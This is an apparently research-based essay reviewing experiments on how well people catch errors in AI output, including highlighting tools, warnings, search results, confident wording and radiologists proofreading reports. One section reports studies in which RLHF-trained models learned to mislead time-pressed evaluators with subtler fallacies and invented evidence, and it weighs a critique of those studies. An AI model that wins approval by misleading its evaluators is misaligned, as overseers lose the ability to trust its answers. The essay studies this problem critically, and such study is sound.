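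The researchers planted several errors and deliberately left them unhighlighted to check how closely participants were reading. They do not say whether the highlighted errors and the omissions were ChatGPT's own, and their results do not separate planted errors from natural ones. Participants were told that the highlighting came from a tool Accenture might develop, but a mixture of algorithms and people had produced it, so an automatic tool might be less accurate.

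Four of the seven authors worked at Accenture, which had an interest in the tool, and their article in MIT Sloan Management Review gives no error counts. The difference between 17% and roughly 50% is too large to dismiss on those grounds. But the six-point difference between the two highlighted groups could easily be chance, because each group had fewer than 50 people if the groups were about equal in size. Purple highlighting therefore seems to have slowed people down a lot without helping them find omissions.

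The finished summaries were still 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text on a measure of word similarity. When people keep that much of a draft, most errors they fail to notice will probably end up in the final document.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

Unlike a false statement, an omission gives readers no suspicious detail to question, such as a surprisingly large number or an unfamiliar name. The sentences around it may also read well. To notice it, readers have to compare the text with their own idea of what it should contain. This may be why omissions were the only errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's experiment.

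Without highlighting, participants at Accenture caught only 17% of the omissions, even though they could have found every one by comparing the draft with the prompt in front of them. Recall is probably lower when the prompt doesn't contain the missing information. If a company profile leaves out a lawsuit that the prompt never mentioned, the reader has to know about the lawsuit already or go looking for it.

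On the other hand, some participants may have noticed missing information and decided that a short summary didn't need it. Even people who could read the missing information below the text dealt with only about half of it. If they noticed all of it, and people without highlighting acted on the same share of what they noticed, then the unaided group noticed about a third of the omissions (17/54 to 17/48, or 31% to 35%). If some people overlooked the blue text, the unaided group noticed a smaller share. This estimate assumes that the researchers counted an omission as caught only when a participant acted on it, which they do not make clear.

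### Errors that the highlighting missed

Unlike general warnings about AI errors, highlighting shows readers where to look, but they may treat everything unmarked as already checked. The programmers who received ChatGPT's code reviews, for example, mostly looked at the lines it had commented on.

Gosline and colleagues give no separate count for the unhighlighted errors planted at Accenture, so their results don't show whether highlighting made readers worse at finding them. Higher overall recall does not rule this out. In a hypothetical draft with ten errors, eight of them highlighted, unaided readers might catch 40% of both the marked and unmarked errors. If readers with highlighting catch 70% of the marked errors but only 10% of the unmarked ones, their overall recall is still higher, at 58%.

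An older experiment with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker counted unflagged errors separately. In it, 65 students edited a business letter containing five errors that Word flagged, five that it missed and five correct passages that it wrongly flagged. Students using the checker fixed more of the flagged errors. But among students with above-median verbal test scores, those using the checker left about twice as many unflagged errors as those working without it. Students of all abilities also spoiled correct passages by following false flags. The experiment tested language errors in a short, human-written text. Checking facts takes more effort, so people may be even more tempted to rely on a tool when reviewing an AI-written report.

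Professionals may be less easily misled. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 professional translators to correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, with the original text alongside. The texts were 64 short medical abstracts and social media posts, about 8,700 words in total. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as negated statements, altered numbers and corrupted acronyms. Some translators worked without highlighting, while others saw possible errors highlighted based on earlier translators' corrections, an automatic quality checker or the translation model's own uncertainty. Translators with highlighting corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors.

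Most of the planted errors were highlighted, so that result does not show how carefully people read the unmarked text. The rate at which translators edited unmarked text is more revealing. The researchers report the share of highlighted text that translators changed and how many times more likely an edit was there than elsewhere. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the edit rate for unmarked text. The ranges below cover the three types of highlighting.

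| Share of characters changed | Without highlighting | With highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, marked text | 22–28% | 20–26% |
| Dutch, unmarked text | 11–12% | 6–8% |
| Italian, marked text | 11–18% | 25–37% |
| Italian, unmarked text | 3–4% | 8–14% |

(For translators who saw no highlighting, "marked text" means the passages that other translators saw highlighted.)

In Dutch, translators with highlighting changed the marked passages about as much as translators without it, but changed the unmarked ones a third to nearly a half less. In Italian, translators with highlighting changed both kinds of passage more. Each condition had only three translators per language, so a few people's habits could explain the difference between languages, and many edits were probably matters of style. Still, the Dutch results are what one would expect if highlighting drew attention away from the rest of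 the text.

The accuracy of the highlighting matters too. *HoT* (2025), a study of highlighting in AI answers, cites earlier work in which good highlights saved people time on classification tasks, while poor ones made people less accurate.

Users judge the benefit of highlighting poorly. Most of the translators said that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, even though translators with highlighting corrected more of the planted errors. At Accenture, people in all three groups gave virtually the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Gosline told Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, that this suggested overconfidence. The similar answers are weak evidence of overconfidence, because someone can correct a sentence marked in orange without learning what to look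 for next time.

### Errors carried from an AI's plan into its draft

Some AI tools now show users a plan before writing a document. In an experiment published in January 2026, researchers planted errors in such plans and made sure each draft followed its faulty plan. They recruited 214 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The participants worked in many industries, and a few were unemployed, so they were less specialised than Accenture's researchers.

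The participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks in a session of about an hour and could consult the source material. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written all the drafts, each at most 651 words long.

| Task | Source (words) | Draft (words) | Planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library notice | 22 | 45 | None |
| Report on reviews of an app | 971 | 521 | Incorrect step: emphasise the praise, despite many complaints |
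| Essay on importing medicines | 944 | 651 | None |
| Summary of council minutes | 592 | 510 | Missing step: no follow-up actions, although the task asked for them |
| Summary of a news article | 465 | 118 | Unnecessary steps: add themes the reader did not need |

The planted errors were all faults of emphasis, omission or relevance rather than simple false facts, so readers couldn't find them by looking up one sentence at a time. Participants did not know where the errors were. After reading each plan and draft, they wrote down what needed improving, knowing that good feedback could earn a bonus. The researchers gave credit for naming the planted error or, in the two tasks without one, for not objecting to the sound draft.

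The council summary shows that omissions are hard to test. The minutes contain no obvious follow-up actions, so a participant could have carefully compared them with the draft and found nothing missing. Participants could notice the gap only from the wording of the task.

That draft also appears to contain errors that the researchers did not plant. It states that a councilmember named Richardson introduced the motion and that it passed unanimously, but the minutes record only that the motion carried. A participant who reported this but overlooked the missing actions would have received no credit, because the researchers compared the feedback with their list of planted errors. Some participants counted as missing an error may therefore have found a different one.

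### Prompts to think harder

Before giving feedback, most participants had to answer questions designed to make them think, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. For the assumptions prompt, they identified what the AI had taken for granted in at least one step of its plan, and could choose ready-made answers or write their own. For the what-if prompt, they identified the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. Forty-five people answered only the assumptions prompt, 50 answered only the what-if prompt, 59 answered both and 60 answered neither.

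People who answered the assumptions prompt gave the most accurate feedback, followed by those with both prompts, those with neither and those with the what-if prompt. The researchers reported these results in bar charts without printed values. Only the difference between the assumptions and what-if groups was statistically significant, so the raw results don't show that any prompt was better than none.

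The what-if group also accepted faulty drafts significantly more often than the assumptions group. Estimated roughly from the effect size (*V* = 0.19), the gap was at most about 20 percentage points. For two groups of nearly equal size, the difference in percentages is about 2*V*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of faulty drafts that the two groups accepted overall, and this is largest when *p* is one half.

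None of the prompts appears to have caused needless distrust. People rejected sound drafts most often when they had no prompt and least often with the assumptions prompt, although these differences were not statistically significant.

The researchers do give percentages from a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. Accuracy in the model was 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if prompt, which is the exact reverse of the raw order. The model also reverses the raw finding that people did worse on tasks with planted errors. The most likely explanation is that it counted wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, the adjusted accuracies are 67% with the assumptions prompt, 58% with both, 48% with neither and 42% with the what-if prompt. Someone who wrote "no feedback" on all five tasks would have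 scored 40%, only slightly less than people without a prompt.

Even if the assumptions prompt did help, it may have worked partly by pointing to the errors. For the council summary, one of the ready-made assumptions was that executives don't need to know about action items, which the draft had left out. For the app report, another option mentioned presenting a balanced view of positives and negatives. Participants who opened those steps were nearly being told what to check. GPT-4o helped write the options, so a real tool might produce similar hints, but the result is poor evidence that reflection alone helps people find errors.

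Interviews with 12 other participants suggest that prompts could also help by sending people back to the source material, which both kinds of prompt often did. Seven of the 12 opened the source only after seeing the AI's response. One person had skimmed the app report without knowing where to start checking, and the assumptions prompt led them to a step that seemed to rely on information missing from the source.

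Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, although the combination did not produce more accurate feedback than the assumptions prompt alone. In *To Trust or to Think*, an earlier study of cognitive forcing, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on AI. The designs also tended to be more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort. A company that chose its review tools based on employees' preferences could therefore end up with the less effective ones.

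## Lay readers and fluent false answers

Chatbots write false answers as smoothly as true ones, and most people who read those answers are not experts. Several experiments have tested whether fluent, confident wording makes readers miss errors. Most used AI-written texts of a few sentences, so they can show how style and the subtlety of an error affect detection, but not how length does.

Readers could miss errors in polished text because they trust it more. The errors could also be subtler, since a model that writes better prose can probably invent more believable details. Or readers may not know enough to spot the errors, however the answer is worded. The remedy depends on the cause, since a warning might reduce misplaced trust but wouldn't teach readers the facts they need.

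### Minor and major errors in short answers

For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, researchers recruited 419 people in the United States through Prolific. Each person rated the accuracy of 18 answers to general-knowledge questions, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers, which were two or three sentences long. Six were genuine, six contained minor planted errors and six contained major ones. Readers did not have to say what was wrong, so the task was close to a directed check.

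The researchers created the errors by telling GPT-3.5 that it would win a game by adding believable fabrications to a true answer. One genuine answer gave Napoleon's height as 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below average for a man. The version with minor errors made him 5 feet 4 inches and "notably shorter" than other men of his era. The version with major errors made him 7 feet 2 inches.

In the table, ratings of 1 or 2 count as "inaccurate", 3 as "unsure" and 4 or 5 as "accurate". Half the readers saw a warning with every answer.

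| | Inaccurate | Unsure | Accurate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, no warning | 9% | 19% | 72% | 3.98 |
| Genuine, warning | 8% | 20% | 72% | 4.00 |
| Minor errors, no warning | 25% | 25% | 50% | 3.29 |
| Minor errors, warning | 32% | 22% | 46% | 3.13 |
| Major errors, no warning | 48% | 24% | 27% | 2.56 |
| Major errors, warning | 57% | 20% | 23% | 2.30 |

Without a warning, recall was 25% for answers with minor errors and 48% for those with major ones, with a false alarm rate of 9%. The readers could tell true answers from false ones to some extent, but they were reluctant to call anything inaccurate. The researchers point out that someone clicking at random would choose 1 or 2 on 40% of answers, which puts the readers' recall near or below chance, but random clicking would also raise the false alarm rate from 9% to 40%.

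Measured recall of minor errors may be too low. A rating of 4 meant "somewhat accurate", which is arguably a fair description of an answer with one wrong detail, so some readers may have noticed the mistake and still given a 4.

However, two thirds of the answers were false, far more than a chatbot user would normally expect, and this may have raised recall.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about things people often get wrong, so some planted errors may have matched what readers already believed. For example, the minor version of the Napoleon answer repeats the myth that he was unusually short. A reader who believes the myth has no reason to object, even if the answer is badly written.

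### What a warning changes

The warning that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" raised recall by about 6 percentage points for minor errors and 9 for major ones. Ratings of genuine answers barely changed, so readers did not become suspicious of everything.

A general warning doesn't give readers specific facts, such as Napoleon's height. So if it helps them catch false answers without causing more false alarms, lack of knowledge can't explain every miss. Some unwarned readers must have known enough to doubt those answers but given them the benefit of the doubt. The effect was small, though, and warned readers still rated 46% of the answers with minor errors as accurate.

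The true effect of a warning may be larger than the measured effect. According to the paper's ethics statement, the researchers told participants that the texts were machine-generated and could include hallucinated content. If participants learned this before they began, even the group without a warning had effectively received a milder warning.

With the warning, people disliked false answers more often, but they were not significantly less likely to "like" or share them. This matters because developers can use such reactions as feedback to train their models.

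### What search results change

If readers miss errors mainly because they lack knowledge, showing them the right answer should help a lot. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested this with 560 people. Each rated nine short answers written by GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1. Some saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results for the question, and others ran a search themselves. The table gives their average ratings on the same five-point scale.

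| | No search results | Three fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search significantly lowered the ratings of false answers. Readers rated genuine answers higher only when they searched for themselves. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may distrust evidence an AI offers to support its own answer. They published average ratings but not the share of false answers that readers caught, so we can't calculate recall.

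About 91% of the search results included a correct answer to the question, yet readers still placed answers with minor errors on the accurate side of the scale. Some may not have read the results carefully. Others may have found that the results confirmed the main point but didn't cover the altered detail, or decided that a mostly true answer deserved a 4. The experiment shows that readers miss some errors because they lack knowledge, but it can't show how many they would still miss if they all knew the relevant facts.

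People who enjoy demanding thinking rated answers with major errors lower than other people did, but they were no better with minor errors. They were still more confident in their ratings of every kind of answer. Willingness to think hard probably helps only when a reader has some basis for judging the answer.

The two experiments also weakly suggest that newer models write subtler errors. Readers with neither a warning nor search results gave genuine answers an average rating of 3.98 in both experiments, but the average rose from 3.29 to 3.66 for answers with minor errors and from 2.56 to 3.01 for those with major errors. However, the researchers had also changed the instructions for writing the errors, so the newer models may not explain the increase.

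In another experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also found that the 308 participants relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. Adding explanations without sources made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

Companies may still hesitate to show search results, because readers who had them in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues rated the AI lower overall, at about 3.3 compared with 3.55 for readers without them.

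### Does confident wording hide errors?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied tone using errors that language models made on their own, not planted ones. Several models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative, hidden instructions to sound cautious, or, as a baseline, neither. Prolific workers, who were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers carefully labelled a sample themselves.

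| Instruction to the model | Workers found an error | Researchers found an error | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the workers' figure by the researchers'. This ratio would equal the workers' recall if every text they marked contained an error, the researchers' sample was typical, and the researchers' labels were right. Any false alarms by the workers would make their recall lower than the ratio.

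The workers' marks made the authoritative texts look the most accurate, but the researchers' labels suggest they were the least accurate. A confident model can therefore appear better than it is. The researchers' percentages match 6 faulty texts out of 48 for the cautious instruction and 14 out of 57 for the authoritative one, and in such a small sample that difference could easily be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to attribute to chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledged that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

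Besides changing the tone, the instructions tended to make the cautious texts shorter, with fewer factual claims, and may have made errors in the authoritative texts harder to spot. This experiment therefore can't show that readers would miss the same error more often if a model stated it more confidently.

Other evidence suggests that a reader's general impression of a text affects how they judge its facts. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers a text written for a different request, the workers marked it as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowdworkers, experts and AI judges compare deliberately flawed AI answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

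Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closest to isolating the effect of tone. They took short explanations that an AI had written for its moral judgements of pictured situations, and planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in most of them. They then randomly assigned each explanation a tone, changing only words such as "might", "suggests" and "definitely". Each of 800 online workers read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

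Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. After adjusting for the type of error and other differences, Park and colleagues found that confident wording multiplied the odds of reporting an error by about 0.61, compared with neutral wording. That would lower a reader's chance of reporting an error from 50% to 38%, for example.

These percentages appear to include explanations with no planted error, so they do not measure recall. Recall was 39% for omissions, 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. The average, 58%, is well above the figure for any tone. Readers also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. However, the researchers' chart shows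 the largest effect on omissions, which suggests at least some of the drop was in recall.

The AI's tone did not significantly affect how much readers agreed with its judgement or how much they said they trusted it. Asking people whether they trust a confident model is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are checking it less carefully. It is unclear how well these results apply to factual answers, because readers can look up a fact such as a date but can't look up whether somebody behaved acceptably.

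### Models trained on human approval

Training on human approval could make a model better at writing wrong answers that people accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing small models before and after such training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, to judge a model's answers to questions about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but each answer was short, with a choice between two options and an argument for it. The readers had three minutes to decide which option was right. Separately, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it. Both groups were told what to check, and the errors occurred naturally rather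 than being planted.

| Wrong answers approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, rewards based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, rewards based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call wrongly approved answers false positives, but each one is an error that an evaluator missed. The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

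Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, these arguments were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler and their invented evidence was more convincing. Kim and colleagues found that people rely less on wrong answers when the explanations are inconsistent, so removing the inconsistencies would probably make errors harder to catch.

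Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and concluded that bugs had made the training unrealistic. The software cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, did not receive the passages at all. Under these conditions the model could not learn to answer correctly, and could improve its score only by making its answers more convincing.

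Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two reading experiments with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had barely changed in the original experiment. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argued that cutting text short is common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitated the situation of human supervisors who have no time to check long sources.

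The critics have the better case on whether ordinary training produces misleading models, at least for the reading questions. But they did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators, and their objections concern how the model came to write misleading arguments, not whether people believed them. The original results remain good evidence that evaluators under time pressure miss far more errors when better-constructed arguments support those errors, but they provide little evidence about how often today's much stronger models mislead people.

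### Telling the explanations apart

In most of these experiments, the wording and the errors changed together. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), for example, reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbot answers became more plausible and fluent. The evaluators may have trusted the polished answers more, or the errors in them may have been subtler.

The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment are an exception. Training made incorrect programs harder to read, with more complex structure and fewer separate functions, yet the students approved more of them, so trust in polished writing can't explain the increase. The faulty programs more often passed the simple tests that the students wrote, which made their errors harder to find. The poor readability may also have contributed by forcing the students to rely on those tests instead of following the logic.

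Experimenters would need to vary the wording, the error and the reader's knowledge independently to separate the three explanations. They could start with one true answer about Napoleon and make two false versions, one with an obvious error and one with a subtle error. They would write all three in both plain and polished prose without changing their claims. Half of the readers would receive a note giving Napoleon's actual height.

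If readers trust polished prose too much, they will miss the same error more often in the polished version. If the errors are too subtle, recall will vary from error to error within the same style. If readers lack knowledge, the note will raise recall in both styles. False alarms on the true versions would show whether polish makes readers worse at telling true from false or just less willing to object.

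The explanations could also work together. Readers may treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only when they don't know the answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used geography questions too difficult for most people, so that participants would have to depend on the AI. Participants relied on confidently worded answers 55% to 79% of the time, depending on the language. Comparing how much polish affects readers with and without the note would show whether knowledge protects them from it.

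None of the experiments above varied all three factors. Park and colleagues varied the tone and the type of error, but not what readers knew. Nahar and colleagues varied the size of the error and gave some readers search results, but did not vary the tone separately.

A full test would need roughly 390 independent judgements of false answers in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 50% to 40%. Detecting a difference between informed and uninformed readers would take several times as many. Park and colleagues had about 270 judgements per tone, including judgements of explanations with no error.

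## Radiologists and errors planted in short reports

Radiology reports are much shorter than the manuscripts that peer reviewers read, and they follow a fixed structure. A radiologist describes what an X-ray or scan shows in the "findings" section, then gives a conclusion in the "impression" section. The 120 reports in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (Salam, Stüwe and colleagues, 2025) averaged 198 words.

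The reports in these experiments are short and mostly human-written, so the results don't cover long AI-written text. The readers had to find the errors in an open search, but only within a few paragraphs.

### Proofreading reports in Cologne

Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, collected 200 reports from University Hospital Cologne. A radiology resident planted a total of 150 errors in half of them, with no more than three per report. According to *Can GPT-4 Enhance Radiology Workflows by Proofreading Reports?* (2024), the errors were missing words, wrongly inserted words, misspellings, left and right swapped, and other mistakes such as wrong dates or units.

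Six radiologists and GPT-4 then proofread all 200 reports. The reading times come from Diagnostic Imaging's *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?*

| Reader | Planted errors caught | Average seconds per report |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior radiologists | 89.3% | 51.1 |
| Two attending physicians (qualified specialists) | 80.0% | 43.2 |
| Two residents | 80.0% | 66.6 |
| GPT-4 | 82.7% | 3.5 |

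The best reader, a senior radiologist, caught 94.7%. Each group had only two people, so the differences between groups may reflect individual ability more than seniority.

If the Cologne reports were about 200 words long, these times correspond to reading speeds of roughly 180 to 280 words per minute. At that pace, a reader can read each report attentively once but has little time to go back and compare passages.

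The radiologists' recall was still far higher than the 25% to 37% for the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers. The radiologists had less text to search, and their job was to list errors rather than advise an editor. The errors were also simpler. A reader can recognise a misspelling at once, but has to think about a study's design to notice biased randomisation.

However, recall isn't always high for short reports. In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) planted errors in head CT reports. Their human readers spent 82 to 121 seconds on each report but caught only 33% to 69% of the factual errors.

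### Planted and natural errors in Chinese reports

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, ran a similar experiment with Chinese emergency reports. Twelve radiologists each read 100 reports, half of which contained a total of 64 planted errors. Senior radiologists caught 72% to 94% of the errors, attending radiologists 66% to 70% and residents 36% to 53%. Each reader raised between two and eight false alarms.

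The radiologists took 109 to 193 seconds per report, about two to four times as long as the groups in Cologne, without catching more. However, the reports and errors were different, and slower readers may have found the task harder, so extra time may still help.

Shen and colleagues divided their radiologists into two groups of six to match two tests of an AI model, one without examples and one with six example reports. On average, the group matched to the test with examples caught 70% of the errors, and the other group caught 59%. If the first group also saw the examples, they may have done better because they knew what kinds of error to look for. But the groups contained different people, so the gap could also be due to differences in skill.

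In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) used naturally occurring errors from reports that radiologists had later modified. They gave eight people 100 reports with errors (120 in total) and 100 without.

| Readers (two of each) | Natural errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
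| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Other physicians | 66% | 13% |
| People without medical training | 38% | 17% |

Medical knowledge therefore seems to help people both notice errors and leave correct text alone. As with the bugs OpenAI's contractors had caught, the recall figures may be too high for natural errors in general, because someone had already gone back and changed every faulty report. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having annotators use AI models to help search the reports for further errors.

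Shen and colleagues also tested natural errors, using reports that had failed quality control, from two other hospitals. One attending radiologist caught 72% of these errors and one resident caught 62%, slightly higher shares than readers at the same levels had caught of the planted errors. With one reader at each level, this is weak evidence that the planted errors were harder to catch.

Longer radiology reports may be harder to check. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three radiologists 300 Chinese reports, all containing natural errors. The radiologists spent 29 to 37 seconds on each X-ray report and 75 to 85 seconds on each MRI report, which tends to be longer, but their average recall was 62% on X-ray reports and only 47% on MRI reports. The recall figures understate how many errors they noticed, because they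 also had to assign each error to the right category.

In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, average recall was about 71% for X-ray reports and 59% for CT and MRI reports. In the Cologne study, though, all three groups of radiologists did slightly better on CT and MRI reports than on X-ray reports. These reports differ in more than length, so the errors planted in them may affect detection more than length does.

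### Which types of error readers caught

Both Shen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues published results for individual readers by type of error. The table combines them into groups.

| Error type | Planted: senior radiologists | Planted: attendings | Planted: residents | Natural: radiologists | Natural: other physicians | Natural: no medical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 75% | 67% | 44% | 73% | 63% | 19% |
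| Insertion | 88% | 59% | 41% | 78% | 55% | 32% |
| Spelling (planted) or meaning (natural) | 77% | 64% | 54% | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Wrong side or location | 88% | 75% | 57% | 91% | 88% | 48% |
| Other | 77% | 65% | 23% | 69% | 50% | 50% |

(One attending's results by type add up to three fewer catches than the reported total, so the attending column may be slightly low.)

There is no separate figure for wrong numbers. Shen and colleagues put wrong dates and units under "other", where residents did particularly badly.

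Readers were best at finding errors of side or location. Some of these take little medical knowledge to spot, since anyone can see that "left" in one section contradicts "right" in another. But one of the two people without medical training caught 72% of the location errors and the other caught only 24%, so care or effort probably matters too.

Omissions were much easier to catch than at Accenture, where people without highlighting caught only 17%. Many omissions in radiology reports are findings that the author describes in the first section but leaves out of the impression. A reader can find them by comparing two nearby passages, but deciding which findings belong in the impression takes medical knowledge, which may be why people without medical training caught so few.

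### Errors that only the image can reveal

A text-only test can measure recall only for errors that readers could find in the text. Whether readers can find an error depends more on what the rest of the report contains than on the type of error.

Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, give the example of a right frontal lobe lesion changed to a left one. The report contradicts itself if the impression still places the lesion on the right. But if the impression repeats the mistake or doesn't mention the side, the text may show no sign of the error, and a reader needs the scan to find it.

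The same is true of other types of error.

| Error | The text can reveal it when | The reader needs the image when |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | Two passages disagree | Every passage gives the same wrong side |
| Omission | The findings mention something that the impression leaves out | The whole report leaves it out |
| Insertion | The added words contradict another passage or describe something impossible | The added finding is plausible and consistent with the rest |
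| Wrong number | A lesion measures 1.2 cm in one section and 1.2 mm in another | The report gives one plausible but wrong measurement |

Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both tested only errors visible in the text. Zhou and colleagues started with 4,480 reports that radiologists had modified and excluded those that were controversial, those with a revised misdiagnosis, and those whose errors could be verified only by looking at the image again. This left 1,363 reports (30%). The other 70% did not necessarily contain errors that required the image, because some were disputed cases. But the exclusions did remove the misdiagnoses, which could harm patients most.

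A reader can therefore have high recall in a text-only test but low recall overall. If only half of all errors can be detected from the text, a reader who catches 80% of those without seeing the images catches 40% of the total.

Images can help AI checkers too. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 898 reports in which adding the image raised an AI tool's accuracy at identifying wrong-side errors from 97.4% to 98.3%, a gain of about eight reports. These figures measure accuracy, not recall, so they don't show what share of the wrong-side errors needed the image.

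The cited sources in an AI-written research report correspond to the scan behind a radiology report, so the 80% to 90% recall in Cologne is relevant only to errors that a reader can find without opening the sources.

### What these tests show about routine sign-off

In many hospitals, a senior radiologist reviews a junior colleague's draft before it becomes final. This review differs from the experiments in ways that could lower or raise recall.

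Readers in an experiment know they are looking for errors, and Gertz and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both acknowledged that being observed may have made their readers more careful. Errors were also unusually common. Half the reports in Cologne contained one, whereas Yi and colleagues give a rate of 3% to 5% for ordinary radiology reports. If radiologists respond to rare errors as the students sorting blood cells did, they will miss a larger share of them in routine work.

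The ordinary error rate is uncertain because it depends on what counts as an error and how thoroughly someone searches. In *RadCLARE* (2025), for example, experts found 506 errors in 1,000 randomly selected Chinese reports.

Routine reviewers also have less time and more to do. Wang and colleagues write that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review an average of more than 100 reports a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than five minutes per report, including any time spent on the images. But reviewers who look at the images can catch errors that readers in a text-only experiment could not.

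Wang and colleagues' audit of 95,582 reports at one hospital provides the best evidence about sign-off. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports, and senior radiologists had reviewed them as part of their normal work. Two other senior radiologists, with 18 and 21 years of experience, then read the text without the images and confirmed errors in 4,431 reports (4.6%). These errors had apparently survived sign-off, though a reader could detect them from the text alone.

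The audit does not measure the recall of sign-off, because it did not count the errors that reviewers had already corrected. Reviewers would have caught about two thirds of the faulty drafts if they had corrected all the errors in another 10% of the reports, but only about 30% if they had done so in another 2%.

The auditors appear to have remained vigilant even though about 95% of the reports were sound. Their agreement figures imply that both flagged about 3,800 reports and that only one of them flagged another 1,980. If they confirmed errors in all the reports that both had flagged, they must have confirmed errors in about 630 of the others to reach the total of 4,431 known faulty reports. On average, each auditor would then have missed about 315 of the 4,431, or 7%. The true share is higher if both missed some of the same faulty reports, and an auditor needed to notice only one error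 in a report to flag it. Still, the result suggests that recall need not be very low when errors are rare, if experienced people are assigned specifically to find them.

Diagnostic Imaging reported that Howard Forman, a professor of radiology at Yale, asked in an editorial on the Cologne experiment whether radiologists would proofread less thoroughly if they knew that an AI had already found most of the errors. The experiment didn't test this, because the radiologists and GPT-4 worked separately. Forman's concern has some support from the programmers who mostly looked at the lines ChatGPT had commented on.

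## Specialists and false claims planted in deep research reports

A deep research tool is an AI system that searches for sources and combines what it finds into a long report with citations. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), a test of such tools, found that most wrote fluent, well-structured reports but did much worse on the accuracy of their citations and claims, so good writing is little help in judging a report's facts.

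Huang and colleagues planted false claims in deep research reports and tested whether specialists would reject them. The reports were long, factual and AI-written, and the specialists had access to the literature. However, the specialists were given selected sentences to check, with the rest of the report available for context.

### Matching specialists to reports

The researchers first checked some reports themselves and found that even a small mismatch in expertise made people slower and less accurate. For example, someone who specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Adding a second annotator didn't solve the problem, because annotators from a slightly different specialism tended to defer to the first, so agreement rose without any gain in accuracy.

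For the main experiment, the researchers recruited PhD students who had published as first authors and reviewed papers in their areas. They preferred current students to professors because professors in the pilot had often been less attentive to fine details.

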